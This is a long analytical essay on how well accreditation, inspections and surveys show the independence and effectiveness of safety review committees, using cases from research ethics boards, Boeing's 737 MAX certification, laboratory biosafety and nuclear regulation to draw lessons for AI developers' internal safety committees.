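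The accreditation of research ethics programmes is the closest model for AI safety committees, but it also has the thinnest evidence. Tsan (2025) finds in *Does Accreditation Improve the Protection of Human Research Subjects* that nobody has evaluated whether accreditation protects research subjects better or improves the work of institutional review boards. The Institute of Medicine recommended accreditation in 2001 and wanted two government watchdogs to evaluate it, but neither did. By April 2025, 205 US organisations held accreditation from AAHRPP, the only accreditor.

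The Department of Veterans Affairs may be well suited to a study of this question, because more than 100 of its medical centres do research on people and it keeps good records. Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks (2015) describe quality indicators that its oversight office has collected from every research facility since 2010. *Effectiveness of Human Research Protection Program Performance Measurements* (Tsan and Nguyen, 2017) reports that 21 of 25 measures improved between 2010 and 2016 and none got worse.

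But the department had made accreditation compulsory years before the measurements began. It had no unaccredited facilities for comparison and no figures from before accreditation, so the improvement might have come from the accreditor, from the measuring itself or from something else. A government that required accreditation of every AI developer at once would create the same problem, which it could avoid by collecting data for a year before the requirement took effect.

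Tsan proposes evaluating AAHRPP accreditation by comparing data from the year before accreditation with data from at least three years after it. He would count serious unexpected injuries caused by research, studies done without the required consent, and studies done without the required IRB approval. The AI equivalents might be incidents caused by models the committee had cleared, and models deployed without the committee's approval. Unapproved deployments would be much easier to count because they could be more common than serious incidents, which should be rare.

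### What the certificate predicts

No study here measures whether a committee made good decisions. The AAALAC study comes closest. It counted citations for committee oversight and found almost the same number at accredited and unaccredited laboratories (0.70 and 0.66). These citations are for breaches of rules, not errors of judgement, and the figures are unadjusted. Still, knowing that a laboratory was accredited would have helped very little in predicting whether inspectors would fault its committee.

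An accreditor's detailed results may predict performance better than accredited status alone. In several of the studies in the 2021 review, hospitals that met more of the accreditation standards had lower mortality than hospitals that met fewer. This may be because better hospitals score higher, but the scores are still useful for prediction if they are public. AAALAC's public list, however, doesn't separate laboratories with full accreditation from those on probation.

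Accreditation also stops helping people choose between institutions once all of them have it. AAALAC's clients, for example, include all the major American drug companies and the 100 institutions that receive the most money from the National Institutes of Health. The White House accord includes only six companies, so the AI industry could reach that point within a year or two of the first certificate.

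## What surveys and inspection records show about committee independence

An accreditor's certificate is weak evidence that a committee feels free to refuse approval. In surveys, committee members can describe pressure that isn't recorded in the minutes, and inspectors can find failings that members wouldn't volunteer. Most of the survey and inspection evidence comes from medical research, with some from aviation and a little from AI.

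### Members with ties to industry

In 2005, Eric Campbell and colleagues ran the first national survey of American IRB members' ties to life science companies. About 67% responded, and the results were published in 2006. The team repeated the survey in 2014 with a random sample of 1,016 members at 115 medical schools and teaching hospitals, and 68.5% responded, according to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine. The table also includes figures on members who had a conflict of interest, taken from GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) and Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* (2009).

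| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a tie to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Members who felt pressure from their institution to approve a proposal | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Members who thought a colleague had not properly disclosed a tie | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Conflicted members who did not always disclose the conflict | 45% | 20% |
| Conflicted members who voted on the proposal anyway | About a third | 25% |

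Members became more open about their ties, and fewer felt pressure from their institution. But the share with ties didn't fall significantly, and neither did the share who voted despite a conflict. The voting share fell from 33% to 25%, and it covers only members who had faced a conflict, so chance could easily explain the drop. If each survey had 50 such members, the 8-point drop would be smaller than its standard error of 9 points.

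The figures on pressure matter most for an in-house committee. In 2014, one member in ten still felt pressure to approve, although the survey doesn't show how many gave in.

Members may also be reluctant to admit voting when they shouldn't have, and their chairs may not know. In a separate survey of IRB chairs at 107 medical schools and research hospitals, described in the Harvard Gazette, every chair who had dealt with a conflict in the past year said that no conflicted member had voted. Members and chairs could both be answering honestly, because a chair can count only the conflicts that members disclose. About a quarter of the chairs had no set process for disclosure, and only one of those committees required voting members to disclose their ties.

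An accreditor who interviewed the chair and read the minutes would miss the same conflicts. One of the 11 boards in GAO's sample did better by checking its doctors against a public register of payments from drug and device companies.

An AI safety committee would need a different definition of a conflict of interest. According to *Members of the Same Club*, a study of how American IRBs handle conflicts, university researchers could generally hold no more than $10,000 in a company whose product they were studying. AI developers pay many of their employees partly in shares, which can be worth far more. If the same limit applied to reviewers, much of a company's staff could not review its models.

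### Boards that charge for review

Commercial IRBs, also called independent IRBs, review research for paying clients. In *Ethics Review for Sale?*, Lemmens and Freedman (2000) argued that this creates a structural conflict of interest, one that comes from how the board earns its money, regardless of who its members are. They compared the boards to administrative courts and tribunals, where the law has always treated financial conflicts severely. A tribunal whose income depended on one of the parties would be unacceptable even if nobody could point to a biased ruling.

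In the debate *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006), Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott wrote that a company could take its study to another board if the first was too strict. In one of their examples, the wife of a vice president at a large trial company had owned a board that approved some of the company's trials. They preferred the approach of the Swiss authorities in Basel, who gave each approved board exclusive jurisdiction and approved no commercial boards.

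Ezekiel Emanuel replied that university boards have conflicts too, since their members review colleagues' work and their institutions want the research money. He pointed out that nobody had good data comparing the two kinds of board. Still, he thought the regulatory record favoured commercial boards. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had never suspended one, and the FDA had sent a warning letter to only one, compared with hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions.

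That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to GAO, OHRP did not routinely inspect independent boards until after 2018 because it considered its authority over them unclear. It completed its first such inspection in 2022 and found violations. There were also few commercial boards to send letters to, since independent boards made up about 2% of active American IRBs in 2021.

FDA inspections from 2010 to 2021 provide a slightly better comparison. The agency made its most serious finding in 4% of all inspections, but in 7% of those at independent boards and 10% of those at boards affiliated with private organisations. The privately affiliated boards are probably the nearest match to a committee inside an AI company. These are raw percentages, and the FDA considers past violations when it chooses whom to inspect, so they don't show that private ownership causes violations.

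Defenders of commercial review also stress speed, expertise and reputation. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two affiliated boards took about 18 weeks. Independent boards tend to meet more often and have more money to pay members and staff, so their speed does not necessarily mean they are lenient.

Writing for Western Institutional Review Board, a large commercial board, Bowen (2006) said in *Research Ethics Boards* that the board kept its reviews entirely separate from its business and never pressed anyone to change a decision. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), from a Canadian commercial board, said in *Research Ethics Boards* that their reviewers were outside consultants with no stake in the company or in the outcome of a review.

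These arrangements protect individual reviewers from temptation, but the company still needs clients and chooses the reviewers. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, replied that good behaviour by two boards wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. They called accreditation a "soft self-regulatory mechanism" that left the loopholes open.

Commercial review has since grown. Independent boards handled 25% of the research on investigational drugs in GAO's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although pandemic restrictions on universities and hospitals may have raised the 2021 figure. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, helped merge many small boards into a few big ones. Two private equity-backed companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or about 44% of all the research in the data.

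Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed might make investor-owned boards less attentive to harm. A Penn Medicine news release describes a similar argument, that investors' desire for quick returns makes it harder to stay focused on ethics and that following the regulations often doesn't provide enough protection. Others GAO interviewed thought the investment had brought better training and more professional staff. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Accreditation hasn't settled the question, since all the major independent boards already have it.

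### What inspectors find, and how hard they look

From 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 IRB inspections a year, which covered roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. OHRP averaged about seven inspections a year, most of them in response to complaints, and in a typical year it inspected fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees.

Only 4% of FDA inspections led to the most serious finding, while OHRP found violations in the board's own conduct in 52% of its routine inspections, or about 15 out of 29. Some of this difference arises because the FDA figure leaves out lesser violations. OHRP's inspections are also more thorough. An FDA inspection covers up to three research proposals, whereas OHRP sends eight to ten people, who review documents for 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two of the board's meetings.

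Inspectors are much more likely to find bad decisions when they check more cases. If a committee handles one decision in ten badly, an inspector who checks three decisions at random has a 73% chance of seeing no bad ones. Checking 40 lowers that chance to about 1.5%.

Even a large sample helps only if inspectors examine the reasoning behind decisions. Among boards the FDA formally warned or restricted, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which are easy to prove but are weak evidence of how well a board judges risk.

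Inspections also rarely led to penalties. The FDA restricted the work of eight boards in 12 years, for example by stopping them from approving new studies, and OHRP imposed no restrictions or conditions. Two organisations chose to dissolve their boards after inspections.

Neither agency has assessed how well IRBs protect people. GAO attributes this partly to the lack of any validated measure, and notes that IRBs are only one of several safeguards, so an injury doesn't necessarily mean the board failed. Most of the boards in its sample collected performance data, but mostly on matters like volume, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules. Some experts and officials criticised AAHRPP's accreditation for concentrating on policies and paperwork without auditing the board's meetings or decisions.

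GAO recommended that the agencies bring people together to find better measures, and suggested options such as mock proposals and peer audits of decisions. The agencies held the discussions, and by December 2025 GAO had marked the recommendation as implemented, although the government had adopted no new measure. In its advocacy brief *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, Arnold Ventures still asks Congress to have the health department develop metrics that IRBs would use to assess the quality of trials, and include patient protection in its standard of effectiveness.

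Progress on the other recommendations has also been slow, and OHRP blamed staff cuts for delays. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the current number. It also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. That share is in line with how few boards are independent, but each independent board may affect far more people than other boards do. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years.

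### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The industry ties of IRB members are mostly to outside companies. Boeing's certification staff were closer to an AI safety committee, because they judged their own employer's products. In November 2016, while Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, an airliner model later involved in two crashes, it surveyed employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to act on the agency's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The results became public in 2019 through the House transportation committee's investigation of the aircraft.

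The figures could be too low or too high. Boeing ran the survey itself, so employees who feared consequences had a reason not to report pressure. But "potential" pressure might include ordinary deadlines, and the answers don't show whether anyone approved something they considered unsafe. Boeing's figures are still much higher than the 10% to 19% of IRB members who felt pressure from their institutions, even allowing for the different survey questions.

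Congress later ordered the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture and its delegated certification work. In February 2024 the panel issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations, based on company documents, surveys and employee interviews. It thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of its certification unit. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used for furloughs (temporary layoffs). It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

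This resembles Braithwaite's 1982 warning that managers who lose one means of influence over reviewers may find another. A new reporting line is easy to show on an organisation chart, but to find out whether it works, an inspector would also have to know who sets the reviewers' pay and who decides which of them lose their jobs in a bad year.

### Biosafety committees that left few records

A 2008 evaluation of biosafety committees by Margaret Race and Edward Hammond reported missing minutes and inactive committees. The evaluation drew on requests for the committees' minutes, which the National Institutes of Health requires institutions subject to its rules to release to members of the public who ask.

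Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons and criticised the growth in biodefence research. He therefore had a reason to look for failures, but anyone could repeat his test by writing to the same institutions. Missing minutes could mean that the committee didn't meet, that it met without keeping proper records, or that the institution ignored the letter. An inactive committee may also have had nothing to review.

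Asking for the minutes is nevertheless a cheap first check on whether a registered committee ever meets.

### Algorithm review boards

For AI, there is little evidence so far. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. The interviewees worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits, and eight of them described an internal board or committee that reviewed algorithms.

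Five of the eight boards, three in health care and two in finance, could decide whether a project went ahead. The only technology company's board had no such power, and neither did the government board or the fourth health care board.

Of the five boards, one decided by majority vote, one required unanimity, one left the decision to its co-chairs, and the two in finance worked by consensus. These rules affect independence. If approval must be unanimous, a single doubtful member can stop a project, but that member is also easy to identify and pressure. A majority vote spreads the responsibility, but management can win one by appointing enough friendly members.

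People in health and finance described boards that fitted into existing systems for managing risk, and ten of the 17 interviewees said this fit was important for success. Hospitals and banks already have staff whose job is to reject proposals that are too risky, and regulators who expect them to do so. Most AI developers have less of this structure to build on. Thirteen interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and some thought internal governance was vulnerable in an economic downturn.

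Nobody had a clear way to tell whether their board worked. Some counted reviews or approvals, and one person in finance cited the absence of public failures. A board that approved everything could do well on all of these measures for years.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that such boards are among the more impactful forms of internal governance, but their interviews support only the narrower conclusion that several organisations have given a board real authority. The researchers approached 35 people, partly through conferences and personal contacts, and those who agreed may have cared more about the subject than their colleagues did. Interviewees described their own organisations, and the researchers did not check these accounts against records of decisions. The study included only one board from a technology company, so it can't show how common powerless boards are in that industry.

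Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of the people who review models at frontier AI developers. Such a survey would be hard to keep anonymous. If six companies each had a committee of ten, there would be only 60 people to ask, and a chair could probably guess who had complained.

Survey researchers use a method called randomised response for sensitive questions like this. Each member privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person felt pressure. If 36 of the 60 answered "yes", about 30 of those answers would come from heads. The other 6 would come from the 30 or so people who answered truthfully, which gives an estimate that about 20% of members had felt pressure. With so few people, chance in the coin tosses could make that estimate wrong by more than 20 percentage points.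 The method would work better if the survey also covered the engineers and managers who bring proposals to the committees.

### Capture or overload

Most of the faults on record at IRBs look like overload, poor records or unclear rules. Members of university and hospital boards are often unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and their reviews can take months. A board that existed to please researchers would probably work faster. Lestou and colleagues, who were defending their own business, blamed the growing complexity of research, scarce resources and a lack of the right expertise. The GAO report gives their view some support.

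A trial on premature babies shows how a serious failure can happen without any sign of capture. The trial compared lower and higher oxygen levels, both within accepted guidelines, at 22 American sites from 2004 to 2009. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group. In 2013, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that the review board at the lead university had approved consent documents that left out some reasonably foreseeable risks, including the possibility of more deaths in that group. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it developed guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" meant, and that guidance was still not final in January 2023.

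The Boeing survey is stronger evidence of capture, because employees reported both pressure and fear of the consequences of reporting it. Votes by IRB members with conflicts of interest are weaker evidence, because one vote seldom changes the result when most of the committee agrees. A conflicted member may have more influence by speaking in the discussion. In the 2014 survey, 32% of conflicted members didn't always leave the room while the committee considered the proposal.

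If a committee is overloaded, it should miss dangers in minor and important proposals alike, or perhaps miss more in the complicated ones, whereas a captured committee should be most lenient where the company has most to gain. Testing this would require comparing a committee's decisions on equally risky proposals that differ in commercial value to the institution, but none of these surveys or inspections recorded that value.

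## Cases from aviation, laboratories and nuclear power

Case histories sometimes show what a reviewer did about a particular danger, especially when investigators have obtained the internal emails. Surveys can measure how much pressure reviewers feel, but they seldom record this kind of detail. In the best-documented case, the Boeing 737 MAX, a company employee authorised to act for the regulator noticed the danger about two years before the first fatal crash.

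### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times during a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

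The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what the Boeing employees authorised by the FAA knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records.

In June 2013, one authorised employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of the aircraft's speed trim function, which would avoid stricter FAA requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016, an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and the effect of faulty sensor data on it. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or didn't investigate them properly, and the employee never told the FAA.

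In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots also took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result and had no legal duty to do so.

Either Boeing's authorised staff or the FAA could have stopped the aircraft from being certified. But how closely the FAA looked depended partly on how Boeing classified the aircraft's systems, and Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

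The FAA had its own problems with independence. The House staff describe FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request on other safety questions. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House staff concluded that the regulations were therefore inadequate. If the certification did comply, an accreditor who checked only whether everyone followed the procedures might have approved the whole arrangement.

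The FAA let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### What the FAA took back from Boeing

Congress then passed a bipartisan law, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) notes. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general still thought much work remained.

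The FAA also withdrew Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but it kept the wider delegation in place. In 2022 it renewed that delegation for three years instead of the usual five because it wanted to assess improvements that Boeing was still making, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). It renewed the delegation for another three years in May 2025.

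Boeing got its certificate powers back in stages. From 29 September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks. FAA (2026) reports that, over eight months, the findings on production quality were comparable whether the inspectors or Boeing's staff issued the certificates. The FAA has allowed Boeing to issue certificates for all aircraft of both types since 20 July 2026.

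This is a rare direct comparison of company and government reviewers at the same factories. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults in their weeks. However, they knew that the FAA was comparing the results, which may have made them stricter. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also became more accurate when they had reason to expect a check. An AI accreditor could copy the design by having its own panel, instead of the company's committee, decide every second routine request.

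The test covered only production. An airworthiness certificate is issued at the end of the assembly line and confirms that one particular aircraft is safe to operate. MCAS was a flaw in the approved design, so a perfectly built MAX would have had it too. The comparison therefore can't show whether Boeing's staff would now report a dangerous design to the FAA.

### Texas A&M and the infection nobody reported

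Federal inspectors visited a biodefence laboratory at Texas A&M University soon after an accident and missed it. In February 2006, a worker there caught Brucella, a bacterium that the government treats as a potential weapon. The university knew of the infection but did not report it to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although federal rules required it to, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. In March, three other researchers were exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, though none had symptoms.

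The CDC could stop the work, but first it had to know about the infections. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* reports that CDC inspectors came in 2006 while the infected worker was at home sick, and nobody at the university told them. Over three years of visits, inspectors did find problems they could see without being told, including poorly guarded agents and infected animals, and employees with unauthorized access.

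The Sunshine Project, Edward Hammond's group, found the infection by requesting the university's records. Texas A&M reported the infection to the CDC in April 2007, about a year after confirming it. On the Q fever exposures, officials argued they hadn't thought exposure alone required a report, but CDC investigators disagreed, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M*.

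The CDC suspended the Brucella research in April and extended the order on 30 June to all the dangerous agents and toxins the laboratory worked with. A spokesman said the agency had never suspended a laboratory's work so broadly, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Two months later the order was still in force, and the CDC said it would stay so until the university corrected the problems (CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* describes the findings).

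The case is weak evidence about biosafety committees, because the known failure was the university's silence after the accident, not a committee's judgement before it. It is more informative about inspection, since an inspector who had compared the laboratory's incident reports with its sick leave records might have found the infection in 2006. At an AI company, an inspector could likewise compare the incidents reported to the safety committee with the security team's logs, which the people proposing a release don't control.

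### Envigo's beagles

Envigo bred beagles for medical research at a site in Cumberland, Virginia. The accreditor AAALAC visited such sites every three years, and the USDA inspected them under the Animal Welfare Act. In four visits between July 2021 and March 2022, USDA inspectors documented more than 70 violations, according to National Geographic. In one violation, 13 nursing mothers with 78 puppies had gone without food for 42 hours.

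The site very probably had AAALAC's accreditation throughout this period. National Geographic described it as an AAALAC member after the March 2022 inspection. The Farmville Herald's *Envigo's accreditation should be yanked, recommends watchdog* reported that a campaign group had urged AAALAC to withdraw the accreditation after federal inspectors found the bodies of more than 150 puppies, so decomposed that staff had evidently not noticed the deaths. AAALAC may have put the site on probation, but its public list wouldn't have shown this.

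AAALAC also received warnings. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA, 2021) wrote to it on 15 December 2021, listing untreated animals and missing records and alleging that Envigo had refused to let federal officials inspect the site fully. AAALAC visits once every three years, so the chance of a visit falling within a given ten months is only about 28%. An accreditor on that schedule has to act on complaints and other inspectors' reports, or it will miss most of what goes wrong.

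The USDA's citations didn't stop the breeding either. The US Department of Justice (2022) sued Envigo on 19 May 2022, ten months after the first of those inspections, and the company closed the site that year. In June 2024, it pleaded guilty to conspiring to knowingly violate the Animal Welfare Act and agreed to pay more than $35 million, the largest fine in an animal welfare case, according to dvm360's *Dog-breeding research company to be sentenced for inhumane treatment of Beagles* (2024).

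The Envigo case shows that a facility can keep its AAALAC accreditation through months of published government findings against it. An AI accreditor could prevent this with a rule requiring a visit within, say, 30 days of any serious finding by a regulator. Because Envigo is only one site, the comparison of citation rates at accredited and unaccredited laboratories is better evidence of how often AAALAC accredits bad facilities.

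### Four days at Johns Hopkins

In 2001, federal officials stopped most human research at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study, died. She had inhaled hexamethonium on 4 May and died on 2 June. Doctors had once used the drug to treat high blood pressure, but the FDA no longer approved it for any use. The university's institutional review board (IRB) had approved the study. A Hopkins committee later concluded that the IRB should have asked the researcher to get the FDA's opinion.

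On 19 July, OHRP suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reports that the order covered about 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 patients and volunteers. OHRP exempted studies that were in the participants' best interests, such as those treating people with fatal diseases. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002) notes that two parts of the university, including the School of Public Health, were also exempt.

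Hopkins called the decision "unwarranted" and said it could devastate ongoing trials, according to News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* (2001). On 23 July, OHRP approved a plan to correct the problems and resume research (PBS NewsHour, *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research*, 2001).

It's impressive that a small office suspended research at Hopkins, which received more money from the National Institutes of Health than any other medical school, including $277 million a year for research on people. But the suspension lasted only four days, equivalent to about $3 million of that funding, and nobody could have repaired the review of 2,400 studies in that time. OHRP accepted a promise of reform, perhaps because a longer suspension would have harmed patients who had nothing to do with the asthma study.

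The FAA could keep Boeing from certifying the MAX for six years because FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead, so airlines could still get aircraft. OHRP had no substitute review system to offer Hopkins. An AI accreditor would have the same difficulty unless it arranged a substitute in advance, such as a panel that could take over a suspended committee's reviews. With that in place, the accreditor could withdraw accreditation for months without shutting the company down.

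OHRP's exemptions also suggest a more limited penalty. If a developer's committee lost its accreditation, the developer could keep serving existing models but could not release new ones or give its internal models new permissions. Politicians would tolerate this more easily than a total shutdown, which makes the threat more believable.

### A committee on the regulator's terms

Britain requires the operator of a nuclear site to have a safety committee and gives the regulator a lot of control over it. Condition 13 of the standard site licence sets the rules, and breaching a licence condition is an offence. The guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR, wrote for its inspectors explains how the condition works:

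- The operator appoints at least seven members, at least one of them independent. Five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one.
- ONR receives each member's qualifications and work history, and can have a member removed.
- The operator can't change the committee's terms of reference without ONR's approval.
- ONR gets a full record of each meeting within 14 days and can demand the papers.
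- An operator that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons.

Under the guide's definition, an independent member can't be an employee, director, contractor or consultant of the operator, and can't benefit from the operator other than through the fee for sitting on the committee. Under the same test, nobody with shares in an AI developer could be an independent member of its committee.

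ONR insists that the committee only advises, and its inspectors check that the operator doesn't ask the committee to approve anything. This keeps the operator's management responsible for safety. Management can also overrule the committee if it is willing to explain itself to ONR, but ONR then learns of the dispute in time to use its own powers. This duty to explain resembles the one Braithwaite proposed for compliance directors, except that it falls on the company.

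A point counts as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition, and the operator may reject lesser points without telling ONR. Deciding which points are lesser takes judgement, and a chair who wanted to avoid a dispute could record a serious objection as a comment. Inspectors therefore need to read the minutes for objections as well as formal advice.

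ONR closely checks even trivial changes to a committee's terms. In September 2025, the company building the Hinkley Point C power station asked to amend its committee's terms, mainly to reflect a director's new job title and updated guidance. ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) recommends approval. The assessor compared the old and new texts, consulted a specialist, read the minutes in which the committee supported the changes, and noticed that the chief executive's title was out of date.

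This assessment came out in June 2026, nine months after the request. An AI company could release several models in that time, so an AI accreditor would need a quick way to approve changes of job title. But a company under this system can't quietly rewrite its committee's powers between models, as AI developers can with their safety frameworks. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook*, the regulator can also withdraw its approval of the terms later.

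The arrangement is a good model for giving an outsider information and control, but there is little evidence on whether the committees make nuclear sites safer. ONR's guide warns that good compliance with condition 13 doesn't necessarily mean a committee is effective. Because the condition is part of the standard licence, Britain has no similar sites without committees for comparison.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

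The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the country belongs to it. Most of what follows comes from the chapter INPO wrote about itself in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026).

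An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. In the fuller reviews, 18 to 25 experts, some from other plants, watch staff at work and test control room crews in simulated emergencies. The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Between visits, INPO staff monitor the plant's operating data for signs of decline.

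The industry's mutual insurer receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect a utility's premiums. If a utility ignores INPO's concerns, INPO's chief executive can raise them with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, and finally suspend the utility's membership. INPO must also make sure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal regulations that the utility hasn't reported itself.

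INPO's accreditation covers the plants' training programmes and not their safety committees. A separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit each programme, renews accreditation every six years, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC endorsed this system in 1985 and held off writing its own training rules so that the industry could continue improving its programmes, according to the NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry*. The NRC has since adopted a training rule and accepts the board's standards as meeting it.

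The regulator also makes its own checks. Its staff can observe the board's sessions, and NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023) draws on these observations, inspection data and reported events. If a plant loses its accreditation, NRC inspectors automatically step in to examine the training programme themselves until the plant regains it, and no reactor has to be shut down for this to happen.

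INPO says the industry's performance has improved substantially over 45 years. The median plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output over time, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. Unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, although emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO also says its goal of halving serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level is proving hard to reach.

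These figures are consistent with INPO working, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement it caused. The NRC inspected the same plants throughout, and engineers learned from decades of operation. Every utility belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group. The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weak evidence too. If about 100 reactors ran for 45 years and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident every year, there would be a 41% chance of seeing none.

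INPO's independence is also open to doubt. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member organisations, whose dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry. INPO keeps plant evaluations confidential, which it defends as necessary for frank criticism. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a plant with a low score later improved or was just evaluated by a more lenient team.

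The government's role is now shrinking. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that changes adopted or proposed in 2025 and 2026 cut routine inspection hours by 38%, partly because plants have performed better. A memo by Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records the main decision: one engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of annually, and after an assessment due in December 2028, NRC staff will review the agency's agreement with INPO. If plant performance declined while INPO's work stayed the same, that would suggest government inspections had contributed more to performance than the industry thought.

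AI companies would find INPO hard to copy for another reason. Safety and profit mostly go together at a nuclear plant, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. Utilities also know that an accident at one plant could hurt all of them, and many don't compete with each other. A dangerous AI model, however, may run reliably and earn a lot of money. A developer that delays a release can also lose customers to the same companies whose staff would inspect it under a system like INPO's.

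### What separates the better cases

The clearest difference is how the outside authority learns of trouble.

| Case | How the outside authority learned of trouble | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Two crashes. The Boeing employee's concerns never reached it | The FAA grounded the aircraft and took back some of Boeing's powers |
| Texas A&M | The university reported the infection a year late, after outsiders asked for records | The CDC suspended all work with dangerous agents |
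| Envigo | Federal inspections and campaigners' complaints | AAALAC's response isn't public. The Justice Department sued |
| Johns Hopkins | A volunteer's death | OHRP suspended about 2,400 studies and approved a corrective plan four days later |
| British nuclear sites | Minutes of every meeting and notice of rejected advice | The regulator can intervene before the operator acts |
| INPO | Regular visits and continuous data | Help from INPO, higher insurance costs or NRC inspections |

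At Boeing and Texas A&M, the outside authority depended on the company or university to volunteer bad news. British nuclear operators must report it on a fixed schedule, and INPO collects much of it directly. This difference matters more than whether the reviewers work for the company, since most members of a British nuclear safety committee may be employees too.

Envigo's accreditor had plenty of information, but that was not enough. INPO's system adds a response that doesn't depend on the accreditor's courage. Once a training programme loses its accreditation, NRC inspectors come, and insurers can raise their premiums without INPO's approval. The White House accord has no similar mechanism.

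These lessons come from a badly biased sample. Boeing, Texas A&M, Envigo and Johns Hopkins are well-known cases because something went wrong, and people cite INPO because its industry has had few disasters. Suppose reviewers report to management at 90 of 100 companies, and ten of them have accidents by chance. On average, nine of those ten would have reviewers who report to management, and an investigator who looked only at accidents would probably blame the reporting line.

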